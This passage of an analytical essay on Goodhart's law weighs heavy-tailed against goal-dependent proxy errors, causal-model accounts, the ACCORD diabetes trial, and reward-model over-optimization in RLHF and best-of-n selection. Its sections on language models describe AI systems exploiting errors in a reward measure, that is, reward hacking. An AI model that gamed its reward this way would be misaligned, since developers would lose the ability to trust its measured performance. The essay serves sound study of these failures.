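The proof shows that such a model exists, but training might not find it. Kwa and colleagues think that, with a fixed penalty weight, the measure and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still improve the goal. They are more worried about systems that hold KL to a fixed limit. In their toy model, an AI can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits errors in the measure, and how severe those exploits are. With KL held constant, it can make the exploits more severe only by making them less frequent or by letting quality slip. Once the average measure is already high, the AI loses less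 by letting quality slip.

### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The results on the Llama texts matter more because training doesn't start from a model that writes random tokens.

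Sampling reaches only a little way into a tail, so the paper also reports a search that changes tokens step by step to raise the score. Its best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of about 0.33. The chat model's probability of producing that sequence is around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A model that gave this answer 1% of the time would use over 13 nats of KL to raise its average score by about 0.02, far more KL for that gain than in the theorem.

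This is decent evidence about those two models, but it has some gaps. The tests measured the tail of M, which could be light even if G and the error both had heavy tails, as long as those tails cancelled out. Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Their search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw the goal fall under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between the error and the goal, since answers with a high error may have features that also make them bad. They concede that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. The once-in-a-thousand error illustrates a third alternative, that a bounded, independent error can produce a long fall before the goal recovers.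 If an experiment stops during that fall, its results look the same as they would if the goal never recovered.

### Useless and harmful optimization

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify outcomes by the correlation between M and G among the top fraction α of scores. Goodhart's law is weak if that correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, so more optimization is useless. It is strong if the correlation becomes negative, so more optimization does harm. They also describe an infinite form, in which the average value of G falls without limit.

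For independent goals and errors, they found the following. A power law is a heavy tail such as 1/x².

| Goal | Error | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The correlation slowly goes to 0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its original average |
| Power law | Lighter power law | The correlation goes to 1 |
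| Power law | Heavier power law | The correlation becomes negative |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Log-normal | The goal rises, falls and rises again |

The last row comes from numerical calculations that El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat with caution, and they have not proved it. The row shows the same pattern as the table for the once-in-a-thousand error, so the pattern itself is not mysterious.

Even when the error is independent of the goal, goal and score can be negatively correlated among cases that pass a threshold. For example, if the error follows a power law with density falling as 1/x⁴, errors above any high value x average 1.5x. With a threshold of 10, a case with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, so among passing cases its error and score both average 15. A case with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9, so its error averages 13.5 and its score 14.5.

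El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how selective to be, based on the overall correlation ρ. Keeping a smaller fraction of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be harmful. With a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are far from general. In one of their own examples, where both tails are power laws, the harm starts only when selection keeps about one case in four million. For the once-in-a-thousand error, the rule would set the limit at the top 32%, but the goal keeps improving until selection reaches roughly the top 0.8%. Correlation alone doesn't determine the limit, which also depends on whether the error is spread over many cases or concentrated in a few.

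"Weak" is also too broad, since it covers normally distributed goals and errors, where the goal rises forever. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore adds a benign form, in which the correlation goes to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum. It reserves "weak" for goals that stay below some limit short of the maximum, and "strong" for goals that fall to their minimum. When a heavy-tailed, independent error returns the goal to its ordinary average, the case counts as strong under the 2024 definition but weak under the 2025 one.

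### Errors that depend on the goal

The theorem on catastrophic Goodhart, its light-tailed counterpart and nearly all of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results assume that the error is independent of the goal. A reader of Thomas's post thought this implausible, because a measure can behave differently in unfamiliar domains. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifelike models of faces far outnumber humans. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but not one that contains highly skilled manipulation. The reader didn't expect such errors to resemble random noise. Another reader thought catastrophic failure much more likely to come from an error that depends on the goal than from a heavy-tailed independent one.

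One of the two authors defended the independence assumption as a reasonable simplification. Some features of a proposal, such as a solution to a real problem, raise both its quality and its rating. Others, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone, raise only the rating, and there is no obvious reason for the two sorts to occur together. But the authors accepted that the assumption probably fails in practice. In the reply about the word "catastrophic", the author added that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall. The two had set out to study regressional Goodhart and to show that selection can achieve nothing even when the error is independent.

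Dropping independence doesn't always change much. Majka and El-Mhamdi let goal and error be jointly normal with covariance c, and found that the average goal above a high threshold m is close to

m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2c)

With equal variances and no covariance, this is m/2, as before. If the goal varies more than the error, as they assume, the fraction is positive whatever the covariance. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 when the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5. The goal then falls as the measure rises, but it does so from the start, so anyone with ordinary data would see M and G move in opposite directions. Jointly normal variables can't produce a goal that first rises and then falls as the measure increases.

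Majka and El-Mhamdi overstate this result in saying that dependence makes no difference to the nature of the effect when both tails are light. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the goal G is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when G lies between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The error averages 0 at every value of G, and its tail is never heavier than normal. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, the average goal would rise without limit as the threshold on M increased. Instead, it reaches about 0.74 when selection keeps M above 1.1, falls to about 0.32 at a threshold of 4, and then rises slowly without ever passing 1. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because a case with G = 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold than one with G = 0, and at high thresholds this makes it far more likely to pass. Their point still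 holds that making the measure more accurate for the best cases made selection worse, because an accurate score of 6 is far rarer than an exaggerated one.

An error that depends on the goal can do much more damage than this. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's main example, the goal is positive with an average of 1, and the error tends to be larger when the goal is lower. Selecting for M then drives the goal towards 0, its minimum. If selection keeps the top 1% of cases, the average goal is about 0.01 whether the error's tail is light or heavy, and if it keeps the top 0.1%, the average is about 0.001. Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasize that the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, but they compare cases at the same threshold. A given threshold is harder to pass when the tail is lighter, so it represents more optimization pressure.

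The infinite form of the failure also requires the error to depend on the goal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, the error has an average of 0 and the same small variance at every value of the goal. Only its tail varies, and it is slightly heavier where the goal is worse. Stronger selection increasingly picks out the cases with the heaviest tail, and the average goal value among the selected cases goes to minus infinity. Checking the error's average and variance at every value of the goal would not reveal the problem.

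### The claim that harm is the default

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these results to argue that the strong form is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimization. There is always some error, because training never produces exactly what the measure rewards and the measure never captures exactly what developers want. They say the strong form can be avoided only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal, which they find unlikely because human preferences have many dimensions that the measure leaves unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. Since the goal can't be written down, nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm.

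The second step requires more than the theorems do. If the goal and the error are independent and normal with variances of 1 and 100, the error has a much thicker tail, yet the average goal still rises without limit, by 1/101 for each unit of M. For an independent error, the result depends on whether the error's own tail is light enough. Having many dimensions doesn't make that tail heavy either, because the sum of many small, unrelated mistakes tends towards a normal distribution. A heavy tail requires that some single mistake can be enormous.

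Maier and colleagues' argument is more persuasive about dependent errors. An optimizer may gain on the measure because it neglects something people value, as in the model with a shared budget. The error is then largest where the goal is lowest, and harm doesn't require a heavy tail. But this is closer to the different-conditions view than to the tail theorems they cite. Not knowing the tail is a reason for caution, but it doesn't support the claim that the tail is probably bad.

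### Telling the two mechanisms apart

Rare large errors and a regime change can both produce an abrupt change, so seeing one doesn't show which mechanism is at work. The once-in-a-thousand error produces an abrupt change when we look at cases with the same exact value of M, rather than all cases above a threshold. Below about M = 5.7, a case most likely has no error, so G = M. Above that, it most likely has the error, so G = M − 10. The chance of an error rises from 5% to 95% between M = 5.4 and M = 6.0. This downward shift is almost the same as in the two-part formula for a regime change, but it comes from a single joint distribution with independent errors.

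Finding a heavy-tailed error doesn't prove that rare large errors explain the failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown. The measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure scored about 61,000 on it but only 986 on the goal, while another version scored 56,500 on the goal. The errors looked heavy-tailed, but they came from a mistaken assumption about the user, and running the same version again would produce the same failure.

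How far the goal falls is more informative. If the error is independent of the goal, a case with a higher goal can pass any given threshold with a smaller error, so it is at least as likely to pass. The average goal among selected cases therefore can't be lower than in the whole population, however heavy the tails are. If selection lowers the average below that level, the error depends on the goal. If it doesn't, either mechanism is possible.

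Dependence alone still doesn't prove a change of regime, because one joint distribution with a dependent error can describe any pattern of results. An investigator can more usefully ask whether the error comes from the individual case or from the conditions that produced the case. To test this, the investigator can take the cases that the measure overrated most, identify the conditions they share, collect new cases under those conditions without looking at their scores, and then measure both M and G in the new cases.

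If the original errors were rare flukes, new cases under the same conditions should have ordinary errors. An error with a chance of one in 1,000 will probably not appear in a hundred new cases, but an error produced by the conditions should appear in most of them. For a language model whose top-scoring answers are long and confident but wrong, investigators can collect other long, confident answers to similar questions, whatever their scores, and have people check them. The average error will usually shrink somewhat even when the conditions are to blame, because the original top scores were partly due to luck. An average that stays clearly above the one for ordinary cases suggests that the conditions are to blame. The test needs a direct way to measure the goal and a good guess about which conditions matter. An investigator who picks the wrong conditions will mistake a real change of regime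 for bad luck.

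## The view that only the causal model was incomplete

On a third view of extremal Goodhart, the causal laws are the same at extreme values as everywhere else, and an apparent change of regime means that someone's model left out a variable or got a function wrong. New cases collected under suspect conditions can show that those conditions cause the error, but not that the causal laws are different there.

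The recommendation system with a shared budget is easy to redescribe this way. Plotted against M alone, the goal G follows one formula up to M = 10 and a different one after that. A model that includes all four attributes needs only one set of rules for all values of M. G is always the sum of the attributes, and their squares never add up to more than 100. The second formula appears only because a plot of G against M leaves out diversity and well-being.

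The reversal above M = 5 can be rewritten too. Let X be the amount by which M exceeds 5, or zero if it doesn't. X might be the excess heat in a machine run above its rated speed. Then G = M − 2X at every value of M, which equals 10 − M above 5, as before.

Manheim and Garrabrant, who defined regime change, come close to this view because they accept that an omitted variable can produce one. They consider a goal that depends on both the measure and a second cause, X, which the decision-maker ignored. If X has the same distribution as the noise the decision-maker had already assumed, the regressional problem gets worse. If it has a different distribution, the result is model insufficiency. If X contains a nonlinearity, "it is a regime change". They add that their earlier examples of extremal Goodhart are of these types.

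### Errors of structure, function and randomness

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, by Mateusz, turns this view into a classification, based on the ideas of a colleague at the research group Convergence Analysis. It starts from three variables: the intervention, which the decision-maker sets; the target, which is the goal G; and the measurement, which the decision-maker uses to track the target. Someone who knew all the relevant facts about how these are related could in principle work out the best action. Goodhart problems therefore come only from ignorance or a lack of computing power.

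A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A function determines each variable's value from the variables that point to it and a random component. A diagram can be wrong in three ways.

- Structure: a variable or an arrow is missing, or one is there that shouldn't be. Researchers developed Alzheimer's drugs that target amyloid plaques, but if the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help.
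- Function: the arrows are right but a formula is wrong. Biologists once expected an animal's resting metabolism to grow with the 2/3 power of its mass, and Max Kleiber's observations pointed to the 3/4 power. For an animal twice as heavy as another, the two rules differ by 6%. For one a thousand times as heavy, they differ by 78%.
- Randomness: the formula is right but the random component has a different distribution from the assumed one. A planner who thinks accident severities are light-tailed when they are heavy-tailed will prepare too little for the worst accidents.

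Mateusz combines these with three reasons for the error, which gives nine kinds of failure. In a learning failure, the model was already wrong when someone learned it. In a transfer failure, it was right then, but the world changed before anyone used it. In a non-interference failure, it would have stayed right if the decision-maker hadn't acted. The same event can be a different kind of failure for different people. When the Bank of England's money equations broke down after 1971, an outside forecaster suffered a transfer failure, but the authorities suffered a non-interference failure because their own reform had changed how banks behaved.

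Model insufficiency fits this scheme easily because it is an error of function that was present from the start. Statistical tail divergence is an error of randomness if someone assumed a light tail when the tail was heavy. But Mateusz counts a disappointing result as a Goodhart failure only if better knowledge would have led to a different choice. The top scorer is still the best choice when errors are independent and normal, so there is no failure even though G falls well short of M. There is a failure in the example with the error of 10 that occurs once in a thousand cases, because anyone who knew about that error would have stopped at a threshold of about 2.4.

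Regime change is harder to classify. Mateusz puts all of extremal Goodhart under errors of function, which fits a two-part formula whose second part nobody had learned. But when a neglected variable causes the change, his own definitions make it an error of structure. The reason for the failure is also debatable. Much of the disagreement is about whether a "correct" model must cover all possible values or only those observed so far. Manheim and Garrabrant consider someone who learned the ordinary range perfectly to have the correct relationship. Mateusz requires functions to hold for every value the decision-maker might choose, so on his account that person's model was wrong all along.

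### Why an intervention can't break a correct diagram

Intervening on a variable in a causal diagram means fixing its value by hand, which cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves every other function unchanged. A correct diagram therefore already gives the result of any intervention. If the result is surprising, some function must have depended on a variable that the diagram left out. Mateusz concludes that non-interference failures are, strictly speaking, impossible. An action that seems to have broken the causal structure had side effects that the diagram didn't include.

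Suppose a planner builds so many windmills that they change the wind. The planner's diagram has an arrow to wind speed from the site, but none from the number of windmills. With that arrow added, the same diagram covers both the first windmill and the hundredth. A planner who also knew how windmills affect the wind would build fewer of them or expect less from each, though Manheim and Garrabrant see no misunderstanding here. Manheim himself wrote in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, also from 2018, that causal Goodhart is "always a mistake of understanding".

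Mateusz's argument is valid, but its conclusion is true by definition. A correct diagram is one that predicts the result of every intervention, so a defender of the view can add another variable whenever a prediction fails, and no observation could count against the view. The argument is therefore little help in judging whether conditions at extreme values resemble those elsewhere. One large diagram could include the gauge that reads too low in a gale and the disorder behind an extreme height, but both would still surprise someone working with a smaller diagram. The argument does rule out the idea that optimization spoils a measure by some means other than its ordinary effects.

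This view also fits intervention better than selection. Mateusz reasons that the noise in regressional Goodhart must be an arrow running directly from the intervention to the measure, because nothing in a diagram can affect a random component. Selection doesn't need such an arrow, because best-of-n tends to pick answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, even though nobody has acted on the errors. Someone with a perfect diagram would still get a winner whose score overstates its quality, but would know to expect it.

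### Hidden common causes

A variable left out of the causal model often affects both the measure and the goal. In the example from Gao and colleagues, informativeness makes answers both long and good, so length does not predict quality among equally informative answers. Manheim and Garrabrant note that selecting cases with one fixed value of the common cause resembles extremal Goodhart, since the correlation disappears as it would under a new regime. For example, if a developer filtered out every uninformative answer and then picked the longest one left, length would no longer predict quality, even though the way answers become long or good had not changed.

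In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a paper for a machine-learning workshop, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude that a model that learns from causally related data without taking the causes into account can end up with a measure that departs from the goal. They distinguish three structures, which are the classic common cause, or confounder, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each consists of a goal, a measure, the variables the model learns from and, in some cases, hidden variables. Their abstract doesn't define the second and third structures further. The result supports the claim that ignoring causes is enough to produce the failure, but it doesn't show that every failure arises this way.

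### Which mistakes caution can prevent

Even if all these failures are mistakes about causes, some may be easier to avoid than others. Manheim regards regressional and extremal failures as over-optimization mistakes that people should be able to prevent. He says they should never optimize a fixed measure without limit, and when conditions are unfamiliar, they should go slowly and check the results against something other than the measure. He considers this a well-defined problem, though not an easy one.

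Manheim thinks caution helps less when the decision-maker's own action changes the causal relationships. In his example, a regulator kills birds because they eat crops, without allowing for the pests that the birds also eat. A careful regulator might choose the plan with the smallest predicted side effects, or ask other people to approve the predicted outcome. Both precautions rely on the same faulty model that recommended killing the birds, so neither would reveal the problem. Manheim also expects such mistakes to appear mainly after a system is in full use, because in tests people choose which actions to allow with the relevant causes in mind.

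One reader replied that a good decision-maker would know about this danger and act conservatively where it was high. Manheim wasn't convinced that existing research dealt with the problem, but he conceded that an AI might be able to identify areas where causes are poorly understood and take extra care there.

The difference between the two groups is smaller than Manheim suggests. A regulator who removed the birds from one district for one season would probably discover the mistake if the other pests multiplied quickly. Moving slowly towards extreme values helps only if some harm becomes visible before it is severe. How soon the harm appears, and whether it stays local at first, matters more than whether someone selected or intervened. Manheim's point about precautions is stronger, and it also applies to extremal failures, because a check based on a model's own predictions can't find what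 the model leaves out.

### The ACCORD trial

A large medical trial provides data to test this view. HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Doctors use it to judge how well they are controlling type 2 diabetes. In observational studies, each additional percentage point was associated with a 15–20% higher risk of cardiovascular disease. Doctors who lowered HbA1c were optimizing a measure, and their goal was for patients to live longer with fewer heart attacks and strokes.

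*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports the results of the ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes), which tested whether bringing HbA1c close to normal would help. The investigators randomly assigned 10,251 patients with high cardiovascular risk and a median HbA1c of 8.1% to an intensive strategy, which aimed for less than 6.0%, or a standard one, which aimed for 7.0–7.9%. After a year, the median was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

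In the intensive group 257 patients died (about 5%), compared with 203 in the standard group (about 4%). The hazard ratio was 1.22, meaning a 22% higher death rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.46. That interval only just excludes equal risk, so chance can't be ruled out. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined were slightly less common under intensive treatment, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The investigators ended the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years. According to NEJM Clinician, 7.6% of the intensive group and 6.4% of the standard group had died by the five-year mark, even though doctors had relaxed the treatment by then.

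If the effect was real, it looks like a clear case of extremal Goodhart, in which a lower HbA1c is better in the ordinary range and worse near normal. But the drugs and other means of lowering HbA1c may have caused the deaths, rather than the low level itself, or the strategy might have harmed a particular kind of patient.

Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, compared patients by the HbA1c they achieved. Among intensively treated patients, the risk of death rose steadily as average HbA1c increased from 6% to 9%, and each additional percentage point was associated with a 66% higher death rate. If low levels were dangerous, the patients with the lowest levels should have had the highest death rate. The excess deaths compared with standard treatment appeared only among patients whose average stayed above 7%, and were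 concentrated among those whose HbA1c fell little or not at all in the first year. Riddle and colleagues concluded that low HbA1c was unlikely to be a main cause of the extra deaths.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the investigators assigned patients to a treatment strategy, not to an achieved HbA1c level. The invented death rates below show why that matters. Suppose HbA1c falls readily under intensive treatment in 60% of patients (the responsive ones) and stays high in the other 40%.

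| Group | If low HbA1c does the harm | If intensive treatment harms resistant patients |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive, standard treatment | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Responsive, intensive treatment | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Resistant, standard treatment | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Resistant, intensive treatment | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Everyone, standard treatment | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Everyone, intensive treatment | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Nobody tries to bring HbA1c close to normal in the standard group, so an analyst can't tell which of its patients are responsive and sees only the overall death rate of 4%. In both columns, intensively treated patients with low HbA1c die less often than that, and those with high HbA1c die more often. Riddle and colleagues found the same pattern, yet in the first column low HbA1c causes all the extra deaths. Their adjustments for patients' characteristics reduce this problem but can't remove it. They also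 urged caution, partly because they hadn't planned the analysis before treatment began.

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to identify responsive patients in both groups. *Polygenic subtype identified in ACCORD trial* describes how researchers picked out the patients who reached an HbA1c below 6% and stayed there, then built a genetic score to identify others like them. Such patients had fewer cardiovascular events under intensive treatment, but similar patients in the standard group had no such advantage. This counts against the first column, although it concerns cardiovascular events, not deaths from all causes.

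A second trial, ADVANCE, also suggests that the HbA1c level alone wasn't responsible. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that intensive treatment brought median HbA1c to 6.4% in both trials, but in ADVANCE deaths were 7% lower than under standard treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ADVANCE patients started at 7.2%, so they needed a smaller reduction. Some observational evidence does point to the level. *All-Cause Mortality in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports higher death rates at both very high and very low HbA1c, but such data can't easily show whether the low level was the cause.

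Severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) was an obvious possible cause of the higher death rate. It affected 16.2% of the intensive group in ACCORD and 5.1% of the standard group, compared with 2.7% of intensively treated patients in ADVANCE. However, Ferhatbegović, Bećirović and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, note that it was the definite cause of only one death in the intensive group. They see it more as a sign that a patient is vulnerable than as a proven cause of death. When Riddle and colleagues adjusted for severe hypoglycaemia and weight change, the death rate under the intensive strategy was still 25% higher. The drugs themselves are harder to rule out because the intensive group took more of them, as *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* describes, and the investigators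 didn't assign particular drugs at random.

A reanalysis by Shakiba, Nazemipour and colleagues (2023), *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, adjusted for patients who switched treatments and estimated that intensive treatment lowered the death rate by 36%. But it counted patients as intensively treated whenever they were taking at least two glucose-lowering drugs, whatever their HbA1c target. By that definition, about two-thirds of the visits in the standard group broke the protocol. The estimate therefore compares taking two or more drugs with taking one or none, and provides little evidence about the effect of aiming for an HbA1c below 6%.

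There is more specific evidence that the strategy affected patients differently. *Pharmacogenetics of Cardiovascular Prevention in Diabetes* (Morieri, Pipino and Doria, 2022) describes two places in the genome where common variants were associated with a higher risk of cardiovascular death under intensive treatment. The 30% of patients with at least two risk variants had many more such deaths when treated intensively. The other 70% had no increase, and they had fewer non-fatal heart attacks. A smaller observational study found a similar pattern, but the result needs further confirmation. *Heterogeneous treatment effects of intensive glycemic control on major adverse cardiovascular events* used machine learning on data from ACCORD and a trial in US veterans. It found subgroups that did better under intensive treatment and others that did worse, each making up 34% of the patients. Searches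 like this can find differences by chance, though these were consistent across both trials.

Of the three explanations, a low HbA1c level has the least support. The strategy more likely harmed certain patients, especially those whose HbA1c stayed high despite repeated increases in treatment, and the drugs may have contributed. ACCORD would then be mainly a causal failure by Garrabrant's test, since the harm came from trying to lower the measure rather than from the low values.

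This reading also fits the view that the model was incomplete. For a patient in the standard group, an HbA1c of 7.5% means that treatment is on target, but for a patient in the intensive group it means that months of additional treatment have failed. A model containing only HbA1c and survival does not distinguish between these two patients.

### What depends on the answer

If the genetic findings hold up, doctors could intensively treat only the 70% of patients without the added risk, instead of keeping everyone's HbA1c in the ordinary range. In practice, the two views differ mainly over whether to avoid extreme values. Someone who blames the different conditions there will want to avoid them, while someone who blames an incomplete model will look for the missing variable and may then be able to go further safely.

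The doctors who began ACCORD in 2001 didn't have that variable, and knowing that one complete set of causal laws existed wouldn't have helped them choose a target. Even a correct guess about what is missing may not be enough. In the example where G = M − 2X, an analyst whose data stop at M = 5 has X = 0 in every case. Even if the analyst suspects that X affects the goal, they can't estimate how strongly from those data, though other evidence might let them do so in time.

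## Whether data from moderate optimization can reveal the change

An analyst whose data stop at M = 5 can't solve the problem by collecting more data of the same kind. Suppose that two hypotheses agree on how the measure and the goal are related up to some point a, but disagree above it. If every observation lies below a, both hypotheses give the data exactly the same probability. Bayes' rule then fixes how far the odds between them should move:

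odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under hypothesis 1 / probability of the data under hypothesis 2)

The ratio in brackets is 1, so the observations don't change the odds. Someone who began by thinking the goal was nine times as likely to keep rising above a as to reverse there will still think so after a million observations below a. This is a one-variable case of the problem of induction, and more precise measurements don't help, because the hypotheses agree about everything below a.

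Ordinary noise is much easier to deal with. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the goal is normally distributed with variance 1, and the measure equals the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. A case that scores 9 almost certainly has a goal value of −1, and a case that scores −9 almost certainly has a goal value of 1, so the lower score belongs to the better case. An analyst can learn this pattern from ordinary cases and then remove nearly all the noise. A change of regime above a can't be learned this way, because cases below a show no sign of it.

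Ordinary data rule out changes at lower values, but how much that should reassure someone depends on what they assumed beforehand. Suppose one person is sure that the relation changes somewhere between M = 0 and M = 100, with every point equally likely. Data that show no change up to M = 5 rule out 5% of the possibilities and raise the chance of a change between 5 and 6 from 1% to 1.05%. Another person thinks the relation has a 50% chance of holding through each doubling of M. For that person, if the data show no change up to 5, there is still a 50% chance of a change before 10, and if they show none up to 50, there is still a 50% chance of a change before 100. Both people have reasoned correctly from the same data, and no data from below a can show which of them started from the better assumption.

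### When high scores are possible but rare

Often the ordinary range has no sharp upper end. High-scoring cases are possible, but so rare that an ordinary sample will probably contain none. A weaker version of the argument applies here, because collecting more data does help, though slowly.

Suppose a fraction p of cases are failures, meaning cases with a high measure and a poor goal value. The chance that n random tests contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

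n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance. After 1,000 clean tests, the analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%.

A failure rate of 0.3% would still be too high for someone who plans to use best-of-10,000, which picks from roughly the top 0.01% of cases. At that rate, 10,000 draws contain 30 failures on average, and the chance that they contain none is about one in ten trillion. If failures outscore everything else, the selected case will almost certainly be a failure. To be 95% confident that a set of 10,000 draws has at most a 5% chance of containing a failure, the analyst needs about 584,000 tests with no failures, or about 58 tests per draw.

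These figures show what is consistent with the test results, and the true failure rate may be far lower. Failures also harm selection only if they score highly. But the tests can't rule out a failure rate high enough to ruin best-of-10,000 selection, because it covers ten times as many cases as the tests did.

### A boundary without a new law

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a mathematical example in which the measure tracks the goal well in ordinary data, but the goal still falls at the extreme. The measure and the goal follow a correlated normal distribution, but only points within a certain distance of the origin are possible. As someone draws more points and keeps the one with the highest measure, both values improve at first. With enough draws, which point is kept depends on the boundary rather than the correlation, and the goal falls.

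Suppose the measure M and the goal G each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and the boundary is a circle of radius 5 centered at the origin. The ordinary trend, G = 0.8M, leaves the circle where M² + (0.8M)² = 25, at M ≈ 3.9. Without the boundary, fewer than one case in 20,000 would score above that point. With the boundary, only about one in 80,000 does. At M = 5, G can only be 0.

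| M | Goal predicted by the trend | Actual average goal | Share of cases with a higher M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 1 in 800 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.68 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.59 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.98 | 1 in 130 million |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | none |

The same normal distribution describes every possible case, and no new causal law takes effect at M = 3.9. The boundary only removes impossible cases. These make up about one in 4,900 cases in the full normal distribution, and their absence leaves no record in the data. An analyst with 1,000 cases would find the slope of 0.8 and have no reason to doubt it.

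A much larger sample would reveal the boundary, because the circle already curves inwards below M = 3.9. Among 640,000 cases, about 100 would score above 3.5. Their goal values would average about 2.7 instead of the 2.9 the trend predicts, and with 100 cases that gap is too large to be due to chance. The example therefore fits the weaker argument, in which moderate data contain slight evidence of the change.

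The kind of optimization also matters. Even best-of-a-million sampling would usually select a case with M around 4 and a goal value around 2.5, close to the highest average in the table. Random sampling would practically never reach the point where G = 0, but an optimizer that adjusts a case step by step to raise M could reach it directly.

### Why good test results don't settle the matter

Developers usually check whether a reward model is safe to optimize by measuring how well it predicts human judgements on examples kept out of its training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind this kind of training, explains why a good result isn't enough. The check averages over the answers in the test set, but optimization favors answers that the reward model scores too highly. Optimization also changes which answers the language model writes, so answers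 that were rare or absent in the test set can become common.

Gao and colleagues describe how a reward model can learn a false rule from accurate data. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that more length always means more quality, even though beyond some length it doesn't. They class such failures as extremal Goodhart and expected them to be the main reason why performance on the goal fell under strong optimization in their experiments.

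Average accuracy does give some protection, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much for best-of-n. They take the mean squared error of the reward model, ε², over answers from the starting language model. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so the mean squared error among the winning answers is at most nε². It follows that

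average error among winners ≤ ε√n

With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.1 for best-of-100 and 1 for best-of-10,000. The second limit spans the whole scale, so it gives no protection.

A small example shows that the limit isn't far too cautious. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but the reward model gives it a score of 1, and scores all other answers correctly and below 1. The model's typical error, ε, is 0.01, and it would look perfect on almost any test set. Yet best-of-10,000 returns a worthless answer in 63% of attempts. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that for any n, and any ε up to 1/4, there is a case where best-of-n falls short of a good alternative by about ε√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

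So a low enough average error guarantees that a given n is safe, but no error above zero guarantees this for every n. These worst-case results don't show whether actual reward models make errors on the responses that selection favors. Huang and colleagues add that a developer may be unable to predict the n at which more sampling starts to do harm, especially for an individual prompt.

Experiments also suggest that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much training with it will improve the goal. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the goal. They compared the increase in the goal with each reward model's ranking accuracy, which is how often it puts the preferred answer first. Versions of the accuracy score that ignore mistakes unlikely to affect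 training usually predicted the results better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

Rare, extreme answers don't fully explain this. Shang and colleagues also gave less weight to test answers that the language model was unlikely to write, and this didn't consistently improve the predictions. Another cause they identify is that training can get stuck on mediocre answers. A reward model that wrongly gives such answers a low score can speed up progress towards better ones, even though the mistake lowers its accuracy.

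They also prove that if the measure and the goal differ only on answers that the starting model hardly ever writes, training on either one produces almost the same model. The training method they study adjusts the model in proportion to how probable each answer already is, so a very improbable answer has little influence. In best-of-n, however, an improbable answer can win after being drawn only once.

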